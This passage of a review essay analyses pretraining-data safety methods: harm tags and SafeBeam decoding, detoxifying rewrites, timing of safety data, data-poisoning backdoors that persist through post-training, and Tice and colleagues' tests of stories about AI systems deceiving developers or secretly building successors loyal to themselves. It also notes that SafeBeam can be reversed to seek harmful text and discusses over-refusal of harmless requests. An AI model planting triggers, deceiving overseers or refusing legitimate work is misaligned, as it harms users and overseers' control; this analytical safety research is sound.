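General ability hardly changed. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe pages risks a significant loss of factual knowledge, but their own averages differ by 0.1 points. Some of the tests reveal little because they were too hard for models of this size. For example, the models scored 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

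The next table shows the full package at three stages of training. The "safety data" column is for rewriting, refusals and moral education without the tags.

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety data | Safety data, tags and SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

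The rate rose from 1.6% to 38.8% for the standard model and from 0.7% to 23.0% for the one with safety data, so both lost most of the benefit of safety training. This contradicts Maini and colleagues' claim that the rate nearly quadrupled for the standard model and barely changed for theirs.

In every column, fine-tuning on mathematics brought the rate back to between 70% and 90% of the base model's. This comparison is rough, because the base models had to continue unfinished passages instead of answering requests. But it suggests that the new data helped mostly by making the base model less harmful, which left less for later fine-tuning to uncover. There is little sign that the new data made the safety training itself more durable. That would fit with *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues found that Maini and colleagues' models had no consistent advantage once an attacker fine-tuned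 them on harmful text.

### A tag that the model learns to predict

Maini and colleagues inserted a special token before each word of a harmful passage with 5% probability, and never in safe text. A harmful passage of 200 words therefore has about ten tags. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the training objective stays the same. Unlike a control token, which requests a kind of text, the tag gives the developer a running estimate of whether the text so far is harmful.

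Maini and colleagues do not spell out the arithmetic, but it follows from how they placed the tags. A perfectly calibrated model would satisfy

p(tag next | text so far) = 0.05 × p(harmful passage | text so far)

If the model gives the tag a probability of 0.02, the chance that the passage is harmful is 0.02 / 0.05, or 40%.

The catch is that a long stretch without a tag is itself evidence that the passage is safe. Suppose that the wording alone makes a passage 90% likely to be harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. Each word that goes by without a tag multiplies the odds by 0.95:

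odds after n untagged words = 9 × 0.95^n

After 20 words without a tag, the estimated chance of harm falls to 76%. After 100 words it is only 5%, and the predicted probability of a tag has dropped from 0.045 to about 0.0025, although the wording is just as bad. The same drop would happen as a model writes a long answer, because the answer contains no tags.

How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the tag. An alarm with a fixed threshold could miss harmful text late in a long answer. Comparing candidate answers of equal length is safer, because the missing tags reduce all their odds by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. But the model still has to estimate some very small probabilities accurately. Maini and colleagues also put some tagged answers into the fine-tuning data, which should reinforce the tag's meaning but doesn't remove the problem.

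The tagging rate involves a trade-off. At 3%, the same passage would still look 30% likely to be harmful after 100 untagged words, but the model would have fewer tags to learn from. At 10%, the signal would start out stronger and then almost disappear. Maini and colleagues tried 3%, 5% and 10% and found that 5% gave the lowest attack success. They do not report the attack success rates for 3% and 10%, so it is unclear how much the choice matters.

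### SafeBeam

The tag affects the output through SafeBeam, a method of decoding, which means turning a model's probabilities into text. Ordinary sampling draws one token at a time at random, in proportion to its probability. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations going and looks for the most probable text overall. SafeBeam adds a safety check to beam search:

1. Take the ten current candidates and extend each with several of its most probable next tokens.
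2. For each extended candidate, run the model one step further and record the probability that the tag comes next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the remaining half, keep the ten that are most probable as ordinary text.
5. Repeat for up to 256 tokens, then return the most probable candidate.

SafeBeam's third step always discards half of the candidates, however harmful they are. If every candidate is the opening of a bomb recipe, it keeps half of them. SafeBeam therefore needs the probable continuations to already include a refusal or a change of subject, and the refusal dialogues in pretraining presumably make that more likely.

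It also takes a lot of computation. If each of the ten candidates gets ten extensions, the model has to check 100 possibilities for every token of the answer.

Anyone with the weights could go back to ordinary sampling, or reverse the third step and search for the text most likely to get a tag.

### How much of the gain comes from the tag

Together, the tags and SafeBeam lowered attack success after mathematics fine-tuning from 23.0% to 8.3%. The model with the higher rate appears to have had no tags and used ordinary sampling, so the two setups differ in pretraining data, fine-tuning data and decoding. The whole drop therefore can't be credited to the tags.

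Beam search could reduce attack success even without a tag. If a model has an 80% chance of starting its answer with a refusal and a 20% chance of complying, sampling would produce a harmful answer about one time in five. Beam search looks for the most probable answer, so it would tend to return the refusal every time.

Running plain beam search on the untagged model would measure the effect of the search alone, and ordinary sampling from the tagged model would measure the effect of the tags alone. Maini and colleagues report neither test. Guiding the same search with a separate safety classifier would also be useful. If that worked equally well, developers could get the benefit without tagging the pretraining data.

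Sam and colleagues come closer to an answer because they trained models with and without tags and used both ordinary sampling and SafeBeam. But they also did not run beam search without the safety check, so the difference between their two decoding methods still combines the effects of the search and the tag. Their sampling results are averages over five samples, while SafeBeam gives the same answer every time.

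There is some evidence that the search doesn't account for all of the reduction in attack success. A conventionally pretrained model that was trained on the tags only during fine-tuning had an attack success rate of about 30%, presumably with SafeBeam. If so, the search and a poorly learned tag together lowered the rate by only about nine points compared with the standard model.

### Refusals of harmless requests

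A method that discards risky continuations, as SafeBeam does, could easily make a model refuse too much. Maini and colleagues tested for excessive refusals with 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, and had GPT-4o-mini sort the answers into helpful, unhelpful, partly refused and refused. The safety-pretrained model was more helpful than the standard one, but they show this only without SafeBeam. The 8.4% attack success rate requires SafeBeam, so the paper doesn't establish that a model can be this resistant to attacks and still be more helpful on these requests.

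Sam and colleagues tested SafeBeam on harmless requests from the Alpaca collection of instructions. They found that an answer can end in a new way, which they call a short circuit, when the model produces the warning tag itself and generation stops. A developer can replace the broken answer with a standard refusal, but the person who asked a harmless question still gets no answer. Under SafeBeam, models trained with tags for longer refused modestly more often, although a larger share of the answers they gave were helpful.

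Alpaca is an easy test because few of its requests touch on harmful subjects. SafeBeam is most likely to hurt people who have good reasons to ask about such subjects, such as a student writing about a massacre. Maini and colleagues' scale gives some points for the subject as well as for bad intentions, and even a brief mention of a crime can earn a 3. A truthful answer to the student could therefore trigger the tag.

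### Rewriting hate speech while keeping its meaning

Maini and colleagues add commentary to harmful ideas when they rewrite text. The method in *Detoxification for LLM* is designed to remove only the toxicity from a passage and preserve its meaning.

A language model with 3 billion parameters receives a passage of hate speech and an instruction to rewrite it. A smaller model, which has trained on the hate speech, predicts the next token at the same time. When the smaller model favours a token more than the larger one does, the method can reduce that token's score:

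new score = rewriting model's score − α × |toxic model's score|

The weight α rises from 0 towards 1 as the two models' predictions differ more, and a higher α also extends the penalty to more tokens. The method then generates several versions of the passage and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original.

The researchers fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten passages and sampled 25 continuations for each ToxiGen statement. In the table, toxicity is the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, measured for the kinds of prejudice that the rewritten passages covered.

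| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% | 18% | 17.5 | 21.5 | 31.8% | 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% | 16% | 7.5 | 18.4 | 40.9% | 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 16% | 16.7 | 22.9 | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% | 13% | 10.7 | 25.0 | 39.3% | 35.1% |

Toxicity rates on statements about disability, which the rewritten passages did not cover, also fell, from 40–84% to 15–19%.

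These are large reductions, but the paper understates the loss of text quality, which it describes as slight. The perplexity of both Falcon's and Llama's output more than doubled, although Llama's starting figure was artificially low because the researchers used the same Llama model to measure perplexity. The variety of word pairs fell by 40% to 51% across the four models.

In a test with GPT2-XL, asking the model to rewrite passages without the penalty only reduced toxicity from 54% to 48%, while adding the penalty reduced it to 26%. Choosing the best of three versions then kept the rewrites slightly closer to the originals but raised toxicity to 28%. Prompting alone may therefore be a weak way to clean a corpus, though Maini and colleagues used a larger model and asked it to explain the harm as well as remove it.

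The experiment tests fine-tuning more than pretraining. All four models had already been pretrained on ordinary text, including toxic passages, before the researchers trained them further on rewritten hate speech. Years earlier, Gehman and colleagues had reduced toxicity with extra training on ordinary non-toxic web pages, but this experiment doesn't include a similar comparison. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from rewriting hate speech and how much comes from training on polite text.

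Grading is another problem, because the Detoxify classifier both helped choose the rewrites and scored the models' output. The method rewards passages that keep their original meaning and avoid toxic wording, so a bigoted claim in polite language could score well. The paper acknowledges that people could misuse detoxification to make harmful statements look safe. It doesn't test whether the finished models are easier to steer or harder to attack, so its results describe how the models behave without steering or attacks and provide little evidence about controllability.

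### Adding reflections to the whole corpus

Rewriting and tagging both depend on finding the harmful text first. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that even a perfectly safe corpus would not be enough, because a model could still combine harmless pieces of knowledge into harmful behaviour.

Their method inserts short safety reflections between sentences at regular intervals, so that the model learns to assess the safety of what came before. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, which also supplied much of Maini and colleagues' corpus. The reflections made the models better at classifying text as safe or unsafe, and attacks during use or through fine-tuning succeeded much less often. In separate experiments called MedSafetyWorld, reflections were clearly better than filtering or rewriting at preventing models from acting on unsafe behaviours.

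Regular reflections could also avoid the problem of the missing tag. If they appear every few sentences in both safe and harmful text, a missing reflection doesn't indicate whether the text is harmful, and a long answer would be reassessed regularly. The extra text takes up part of the model's training, though, and part of each answer too if the model writes reflections while in use.

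## Experiments that change when harmful data or its labels appear

Maini and colleagues used their rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and warning tags from the start of pretraining. Sam and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, later questioned that choice. They suspected that a language model might do better if it started with harmless text, just as children usually learn to speak and count before they learn about wars and massacres.

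### Starting the safety data later

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They began with only safe text, then switched to a mixture that also contained the rewritten and tagged harmful material. Depending on the run, the switch came at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. A second series kept the rewritten pages and refusals but left out the tags. Each run took six or seven days on 32 H100 GPUs, or about 5,000 GPU-hours, and the researchers appear to have trained only one model per setting.

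They generated answers with both ordinary sampling and SafeBeam, the search method that discards candidates likely to receive a warning tag. The table lists the start times that gave the lowest attack success rates.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
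| GCG attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

For the models fine-tuned on mathematics, one figure caption groups 0% and 20% together as the best start times for ordinary sampling, so the two presumably gave similar results.

With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model. Sam and colleagues treat it as equivalent to models from earlier filtering work, such as that of O'Brien and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because O'Brien and colleagues removed a single subject, while this model's training data excluded every kind of harmful material. The data also excluded all the refusal dialogues, so the model's poor result may come from a lack of refusals rather than a lack of harmful text.

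A plausible reason that an early start helps under SafeBeam is that the method relies on the model's estimate of how likely a warning tag is, and a model that has seen tags throughout pretraining has had more practice making that estimate. For ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general facts first. Safety data could then build on concepts that are already stable, whereas very early safety data might interfere with basic learning and produce shallow rules.

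Their own capability results fit this second explanation poorly. If early safety data interfered with basic learning, the model that started at 0% should have done worst, but it had the highest average on seven general benchmarks. It scored 37.2%, compared with 36.7% for the 20% start, 35.6% for the 60% start and 36.1% for safe text only. Most of its lead over the safe-only model comes from one trivia test, on which it scored 12.7% and the safe-only model 6.0%. The models took this test without worked examples, so the dialogues in the safety data may simply have taught the question-and-answer format. Maini and colleagues used very similar data and found no such gain on the same test. Their safe-only model scored 34.6%, and their model with all the safety data scored 33.3%.

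The GCG result is harder to explain, and the researchers call it surprising. The attack aimed to make each model begin its answer with "Sure". The start time made no noticeable difference under ordinary sampling, but under SafeBeam the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted the attack much better than the one that started at 0%. This reverses the ranking from every other SafeBeam test. The attack was fairly weak, since it ignored the tag. An attacker who knew about SafeBeam would look for a string that also made the tag improbable, and the ranking might change again.

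Under ordinary sampling, the models that started at 0% or 20% complied with harmless requests from the Alpaca collection slightly more often than the others, so an early start did not make them refuse too much.

### Timing or amount?

A model that starts on the safety data later also sees less of it. If the data is spread evenly after the switch, a model that starts 20% of the way through training sees 80% of the full amount, and one that starts at 60% sees 40%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that timing must also matter, because more safety data did not consistently make a model safer in their main results.

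The reply shows that more is not always better, but the amount alone could still produce a peak in the middle. Li and colleagues found such a peak, at a 10% share, when they varied the amount of 4chan text. The same could happen here because tagged pages still contain the original harmful text, so a larger dose gives the model more refusals to learn from but also more practice at writing harmful passages. The best compromise might be 40% or 80% of the full dose, regardless of when the model receives it.

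The pattern could also be due to chance. If the start time made no difference, one of the two middle settings would still come out safest half the time. The error bars for ordinary sampling show how much the results vary between five random samples from the same model, but comparing start times depends on how much they vary between pretraining runs with different random seeds. SafeBeam gives the same answer every time, so its results have no error bars, but that doesn't make them more certain. The same pattern appears before and after safety training, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both tests use the same pretrained models.

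The experiment also can't show whether the effects of early exposure last, because every model except the safe-only one trained on the safety data until the end of pretraining. A better design would give two models the same material, one during the first 40% of training and the other during the last 40%, so that only the timing differed.

### Labels for all, half or a tenth of training

Korbak and colleagues ran an earlier experiment with late labels, using their "good" and "bad" control tokens. They took models trained on unlabelled text for half or nine-tenths of the 3.32 billion tokens, then trained them on labelled sentences for another 1.66 billion or 300 million tokens, respectively.

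The clearest figures concern personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The model with labels throughout produced 1.3 such items per thousand characters of generated text, compared with 1.8 for the model with labels for the last half and 2.3 for the model with labels for the last tenth. The paper describes labelling throughout as two to three times as effective as labelling the last tenth, but these figures give a ratio of about 1.8.

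Using labels throughout pretraining also gave the best scores for offensive text and Python style, though the gap was smaller for Python. Models trained this way were more resistant to attack. When another language model searched for prompts that would draw out personal information, it needed ten rounds to push the model trained with labels throughout to the score that a model given labels only late in pretraining reached after one round.

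Korbak and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each late run, which made the comparison fairer. But the late runs saw only a half or a tenth as much labelled text, so this comparison confounds timing with amount even more directly than the one by Sam and colleagues. They attribute the result to quantity, concluding that a model's alignment depends closely on how much human feedback it receives during training.

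A delay hurt here, although a moderate delay seemed to help the 1.7-billion-parameter models. The most likely reason for the difference is the text used before the switch. Sam and colleagues trained their models on safe text during the delay, while Korbak and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary web text, including unlabelled insults and email addresses. Late labels then had to change what those models had already learned to imitate. The method of control also differs. Ordinary sampling uses no marker, but the "good" token and SafeBeam both depend on one learned in pretraining, and both worked best when it was there from the start.

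Late correction is sometimes about as effective as early correction. Coalson and colleagues' penalty on toxic tokens reduced toxicity by a broadly similar factor whether they applied it from the start of pretraining or to models that had finished ordinary pretraining. The penalty may work late because it acts on the toxic tokens directly and needs no label in the prompt.

### Tags in pretraining or only in fine-tuning

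Maini and colleagues compared a model whose pretraining data included their warning tag with a model that had standard pretraining and whose data included the tag only in the safety training examples. After one round of fine-tuning on school mathematics, the attack success rate was about 8% for the first model and about 30% for the second.

All the researchers' models had near-zero rates before the mathematics training, so the difference between this pair would not have been visible then, although the researchers give no separate figures for the two. A developer who stopped testing at that stage would have concluded that tags in fine-tuning were enough.

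They take the result as proof that a model has to learn the tag in pretraining, but the two models differed in more than the tag. The 8% figure appears to come from the model trained on the full package, which also included the rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and moral education texts. Without any tags, those texts had lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0% or 23.0% (the paper gives both figures). That drop of 16 to 19 points could account for most of the 22-point gap between the two tagged models.

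The tag may still have some effect of its own. Tags and SafeBeam together reduced the rate by roughly 60% in the model with the safety texts, but by only about 23% in the standard model. This is consistent with a model using a tag better after long practice. But the early-tagged model had also seen far more tags, and it saw tagged examples again during safety training. The experiment compares tagging both early and late with tagging only late, so it doesn't show which timing would work better with the same number of tags.

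### Equal amounts, early or late

More recent studies do hold the amount constant. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted comments into web documents and varied when the model trained on them. A language model wrote the comments in the first person, judging each document by a written list of values, or "constitution". The comments covered every document that scored 3 or more on Maini and colleagues' classifier for harmful text, plus an equal volume of harmless text. They averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a per cent of the training text.

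One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another only in midtraining. For the second model, the researchers repeated the documents in midtraining but trained it only on the comments. Both models were therefore trained on exactly the same tokens, at different times. Two control models had no comments, and one of these was also not trained to predict the harmful documents.

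Whether early or late comments worked better depended on the test. In a set of moral dilemmas for AI systems, such as whether to report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug, the early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late model and 18 points less often than the ordinary control. The late comments therefore did not improve these choices. But the late model resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the early one, and both did better than the controls.

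Early comments also gave no clear protection against benign fine-tuning. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on chemistry teaching material, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in some of the original safety examples, equal to 5% of the chemistry data, brought the rate back to about 2% for every model. On the dilemmas, the early models got worse but still did better than the others.

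This experiment gives a developer little reason to start early for the sake of refusals, but a much better reason to do so for the values a model acts on when nobody is attacking it. However, the advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training examples used the same voice as the comments. It was also only about 4 points in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. That could mean small experiments understate the benefit of early data, as Minder and colleagues argue, or that one of the two comparisons was skewed by chance, since they report a single pretraining seed.

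The comparison is also flawed because the two models' training differed in more than timing. The early model learned to predict a document and its comment together. The late model saw the document a second time but trained only on predicting the comment. In a separate test on small models, Minder and colleagues found that the comments did little for constitution-following if the model wasn't trained to predict the harmful documents. The late model had at least learned those documents earlier in pretraining, so the situations are not the same, but part of the 19-point gap could come from training on the documents and comments separately.

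That test suggests a comment on harmful text helps more when the model also learns the text, which is close to what Li and colleagues would predict. But it was a single small-scale run, and resistance to jailbreaks still improved slightly without the harmful documents.

### When the last text matters most

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied what happens to refusals when a developer trains a model further. They made several copies of a one-billion-parameter model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of a single kind of text. One copy got ordinary web text. Another got safety text, which consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All the copies then had the same instruction training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests.

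At that point, the copies refused about equally often. The researchers next applied DPO with the UltraFeedback answer pairs and measured

erosion = refusal rate before DPO − refusal rate after DPO

Refusals fell by 32.2 points in the copy that had finished on web text and by 24.0 points in the copy that had finished on safety text. The 8.2-point difference had a standard deviation of 0.9 points over three repeats of the later training. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task had a similar effect. Refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and by 6.1 points in the safety copy, although both learned the arithmetic equally well.

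To test whether order matters, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies of the model on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The table shows how far each copy's refusal rate fell during DPO, in percentage points, for three sets of harmful requests.

| Test set | Safety text first | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| BeaverTails | 44.2 | 25.2 |
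| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 50.7 | 34.8 |

This is the clearest evidence that order matters on its own, because the content and the total amount were the same. Just 500 million tokens of web text were enough to remove most of the benefit of the safety text. The kind of text mattered too. A copy of the model trained last on discussions of how AI should behave got no consistent protection, even though those discussions contained more explicit refusals than the safety text.

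The protection is of limited use. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the copies' answers were. The safety copy had kept a general tendency to refuse, with little sign that it was better at telling which requests to refuse.

The benefit also shrank as the earlier pretraining grew longer. With the same 500 million tokens of safety text, it fell from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pretraining to 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. In the first case, the safety text was about 1% as long as the pretraining before it. Matching that proportion for Olmo 3 would take about 59 billion tokens, far more than the 219 million, before repetition, that Lu and colleagues collected.

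An experiment with harmless data seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed quantity of music text between pretraining and a later music-only stage, then fine-tuned their 135-million-parameter models on chemistry. Models trained on more of the music text in pretraining were worse at predicting music text before the chemistry fine-tuning but better after it. Reserving all the music text for the later stage gave the best predictions at first and the worst retention. The researchers recommend splitting the data between the two stages.

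The two findings are compatible if facts and refusals fade differently. This is a guess, but later text on other subjects may do little to change the knowledge of music that a model has built up over a long period, while almost any training that rewards helpful answers may weaken a general tendency to refuse. The arrangement of the text could also matter, because Feng and colleagues mixed the music text throughout pretraining, while Lu and colleagues presented the safety text in one block. Spreading safety text thinly throughout pretraining and then measuring how much the tendency to refuse erodes would show which difference matters.

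Feng and colleagues cite Sam and colleagues for the claim that safety interventions work better the earlier they begin. This holds for most of the SafeBeam results, but with ordinary sampling a delay usually helped.

### Whether planted behaviour lasts

Research on data poisoning also shows how long an effect lasts. In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants documents in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, usually only when a particular phrase appears in the prompt. Experimenters know which documents they planted and which behaviour to look for, so they can follow the effect through training more easily than they could with ordinary toxic text.

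The stage of pretraining seems to make little difference to how readily a model learns such behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained three versions of one model on the same planted documents, starting from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and almost at the end. All three learned the behaviour after a similar amount of exposure. Further training on clean text slowly weakened it, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the planted documents with the rest.

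This is evidence against the idea that a model is especially easy to influence early in pretraining. It suggests that timing might matter simply because behaviour learned early has more time to fade. The experiment doesn't measure that directly, because the researchers did not train the early and late versions to the end of pretraining and compare how much of the behaviour remained.

Some planted behaviour also survives post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted four kinds in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and three were still measurable after the models had been trained into safe assistants. The fourth was meant to bypass safety training, but the models had never learned to produce it reliably. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, report that the behaviour they planted in pretraining did not survive post-training. Zhang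 and colleagues scattered their poisoned documents at random through the training data, so their results don't show whether the effects of early or late documents last longer.

Planted behaviour is probably a poor guide to how long the effects of early toxic text last. A rare trigger phrase hardly ever appears in later clean text, so little in that text contradicts what the model learned about it. The words and topics of abusive text are common throughout later text, so further training could overwrite what the model learned about them much faster, or reinforce it if the later text is also abusive.

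### Moving the toxic text itself

No published study seems to have moved a fixed amount of raw toxic text between early and late pretraining. Li and colleagues varied the share of 4chan posts in their corpus, but not when the posts appeared. Sam and colleagues varied when their material appeared, but they also changed its amount, and other models had rewritten most of it. Lu and colleagues came closest, but their safety text paired each unsafe draft with a critique.

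It is therefore unknown whether 4chan posts make toxicity easier to steer only if they appear at a particular point in training. The reasoning behind the 4chan experiment is consistent with either early or late posts helping more. If concepts settle into their own directions early in training, toxic text should help most at the beginning, when toxicity can still be given a separate direction. Late posts would work better if the directions keep shifting to fit the current training data, because the early posts would then have little benefit by the end.

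Training three models could settle much of this. All three would be trained on the same clean text and the same 4chan posts, but the posts would appear in the first half of training for one model, in the second half for another, and throughout for the third. The experimenter would steer each model until its loss on ordinary text had risen by the same amount, compare the models' toxicity, and repeat the test after benign fine-tuning. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so at the scale of the original 4chan experiment each model would need about a forty-fifth of the compute of one of the 1.7-billion-parameter runs.

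## Experiments with texts about AI systems that misbehave

A language model trained on a film synopsis in which a computer murders its crew may learn that AI systems behave this way and then act the same way. Unlike insults and laboratory protocols, the synopsis can't do harm by itself.

### The hypothesis

When a text begins "You are an AI assistant", a base model predicts what such an assistant would do next. It has learned about AI partly from science fiction, news reports and papers on AI risk. If the machines in those texts usually resist being switched off, the model is likely to predict that the assistant will resist too. It can do this without having read an example of the exact situation, because models can absorb a general statement in training, such as "AI systems deceive their developers", and apply it in a different setting. Researchers call this out-of-context learning.

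Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this problem self-fulfilling misalignment in a 2025 essay. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him calling the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical". *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a favourable account of the research, lists several earlier posts, from 2023 and 2024, that proposed shaping a model's values through its pretraining data.

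### Four versions of the training data

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each with 500 billion tokens of pretraining on web text and 50 billion of midtraining. The models differed in what they read about AI:

- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text.
- The filtered model read the same text without most documents that mention AI.
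- Another model read the unfiltered text plus synthetic stories in which an AI system faces a dilemma and misbehaves.
- The last model read the unfiltered text plus stories in which the AI system behaves well.

The stories made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages, or 5.5 billion in total. Many were written as research papers, news articles or lectures. They explained why the AI system chose one action and rejected the other.

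The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, an AI system designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the researchers generated thousands of stories for each of these questions. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching stories, so they test whether the effect generalises.

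On the article questions, the unfiltered base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. Adding misalignment stories raised the rate to 51%, and adding aligned stories lowered it to 9%. On the textbook questions, the rate was 40% with or without the misalignment stories, but the aligned stories lowered it to 6%.

Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model and the one trained with misalignment stories both scored close to chance. Their scores could mean that they tended to choose misbehaviour about half the time, or that they often failed to understand the question. The 9% score is much easier to interpret, because a model can't get it by guessing.

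Filtering out text about AI changed the answers, but this result is also hard to attribute to bad portrayals of AI in particular, because some of the removed text was neutral or favourable. The filter used a list of keywords and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. It removed any document that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, and any that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". One of the deleted documents was a news story about a university discussion of military ethics.

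### The model that read more bad stories and behaved better

All the models then had the same post-training. They were trained first on 2.15 million example conversations, about 150,000 of them about safety, and then with DPO on about 270,000 pairs of answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article questions. In the last column, the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

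| Training text | Base model | After post-training | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Misalignment stories throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misalignment stories in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misalignment stories at the very end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| Aligned stories throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
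| Aligned stories in midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned stories at the very end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

The model given misalignment stories throughout training started out slightly worse than the unfiltered model and ended up better. It also beat the filtered model. Across four system prompts and both sets of questions, its advantage over the unfiltered model ranged from 8 to 21 percentage points.

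Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to target in post-training, as Li and colleagues had argued for toxic language. The misalignment rates appear to support this. Post-training lowered the rate by 24 points in the model with stories throughout, by 10 points in the unfiltered model, and not at all in the filtered one.

However, post-training lowered the rate just as much in the models trained on the stories late, by 23 and 28 points. The model trained on stories throughout was 16 points better than the midtraining-only model before post-training and 18 points better afterwards. So early exposure didn't make post-training noticeably more effective than late exposure did. Most of the benefit of early exposure had appeared by the end of midtraining.

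The researchers' measurements during midtraining are consistent with this. They tested the models every 2,000 steps, or about 8.4 billion tokens. For the model trained with misalignment stories throughout, the misalignment rate fell substantially over the first 2,000 steps, although the share of those stories in its data had not changed. Tice and colleagues call this unexpected and found no obvious mistake in their set-up that would explain it. The models also first practised large numbers of multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so some of the drop may come from learning the format.

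### Other explanations

Misalignment stories helped only when the model was trained on them throughout, and that improvement may be due to a difference between pretraining runs. Tice and colleagues reused an unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as their baseline, while the model with stories throughout came from a new run with a different data order. The two models trained on misalignment stories late are a cleaner comparison because they started from the same pretrained model as the baseline, and both ended up about 10 points worse than it.

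The experiment had only one training run per condition. The error bars, mostly 1 or 2 points, cover variation from prompt wording and answer order, but not chance differences between training runs. Tice and colleagues cite research that found training to be fairly stable across random seeds, and a gap of 8 to 21 points would be large for a chance difference. But all eight gaps come from the same two models, so the consistency of the gaps is not independent confirmation.

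The order of the answers could also have distorted the comparison. Suppose that a model picks an answer by its position in a share b of cases, and otherwise chooses the misaligned action at a rate m. Because the researchers tested each question in both orders, they would measure

misalignment rate = 0.5 × b + (1 − b) × m

A preference for the first answer therefore pulls the score towards 50%, and the unfiltered model had the strongest such preference of the models trained or reused in the paper. If the unfiltered model had the same m as the model with misalignment stories, and the latter had no position bias, b would have to be between about a third and two-thirds to produce the measured gaps. The paper describes the bias as small, so it probably explains only part of the difference.

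Another possibility is that the stories taught the model to understand the dilemmas. Even the bad stories described the aligned option and why the AI system rejected it, and some discussed the misbehaviour as a safety failure. Post-training could then have taught the model to be good in general, and the model would have known which answer to choose. It would have had to generalise to questions about deception and power-seeking, because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. This would explain why post-training changed all three models trained on misalignment stories so much, but not why two of them still finished above the baseline.

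A direct test would train a model on stories that present the same dilemmas but stop before the AI system decides. If that model improved as much in post-training as one trained on the full stories, familiarity with the dilemmas would be enough to explain the improvement. Repeating the runs a few times could also show whether the effect is real. For now, the result is interesting but preliminary, and it supports early exposure much less strongly than the paper's reference to Li and colleagues might suggest.

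### Early, late and very late stories

The experiments that added stories late in training used 500 million tokens of them, about a tenth as much as the runs with stories throughout. In one version, the researchers spread the stories over midtraining, the last 9% of base-model training. In the other, they mixed the stories with an equal amount of ordinary midtraining text and used the mixture for roughly the last 1% of base-model training.

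Stories added later in training had larger effects on base models, in both directions. Misalignment stories raised the rate to 67% when added in midtraining and 74% when added at the very end, while aligned stories lowered it to 6% and 1%. After post-training, the models given late misalignment stories still had higher rates (45% and 46%) than the unfiltered model (35%).

The results for the aligned stories followed a different pattern after post-training. The rate was 13.2% with stories throughout, 24.2% with stories in midtraining and 15.2% with stories at the very end. Measured as the reduction from the unfiltered model's rate, stories at the very end gave about nine-tenths of the benefit of the full set with a tenth of the data. Stories in midtraining gave only half the benefit, or about four-fifths when the prompt included the instruction to be harmless. Tice and colleagues say that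 midtraining captures most of the benefit, which is true of the base models but somewhat overstates the result for the post-trained ones.

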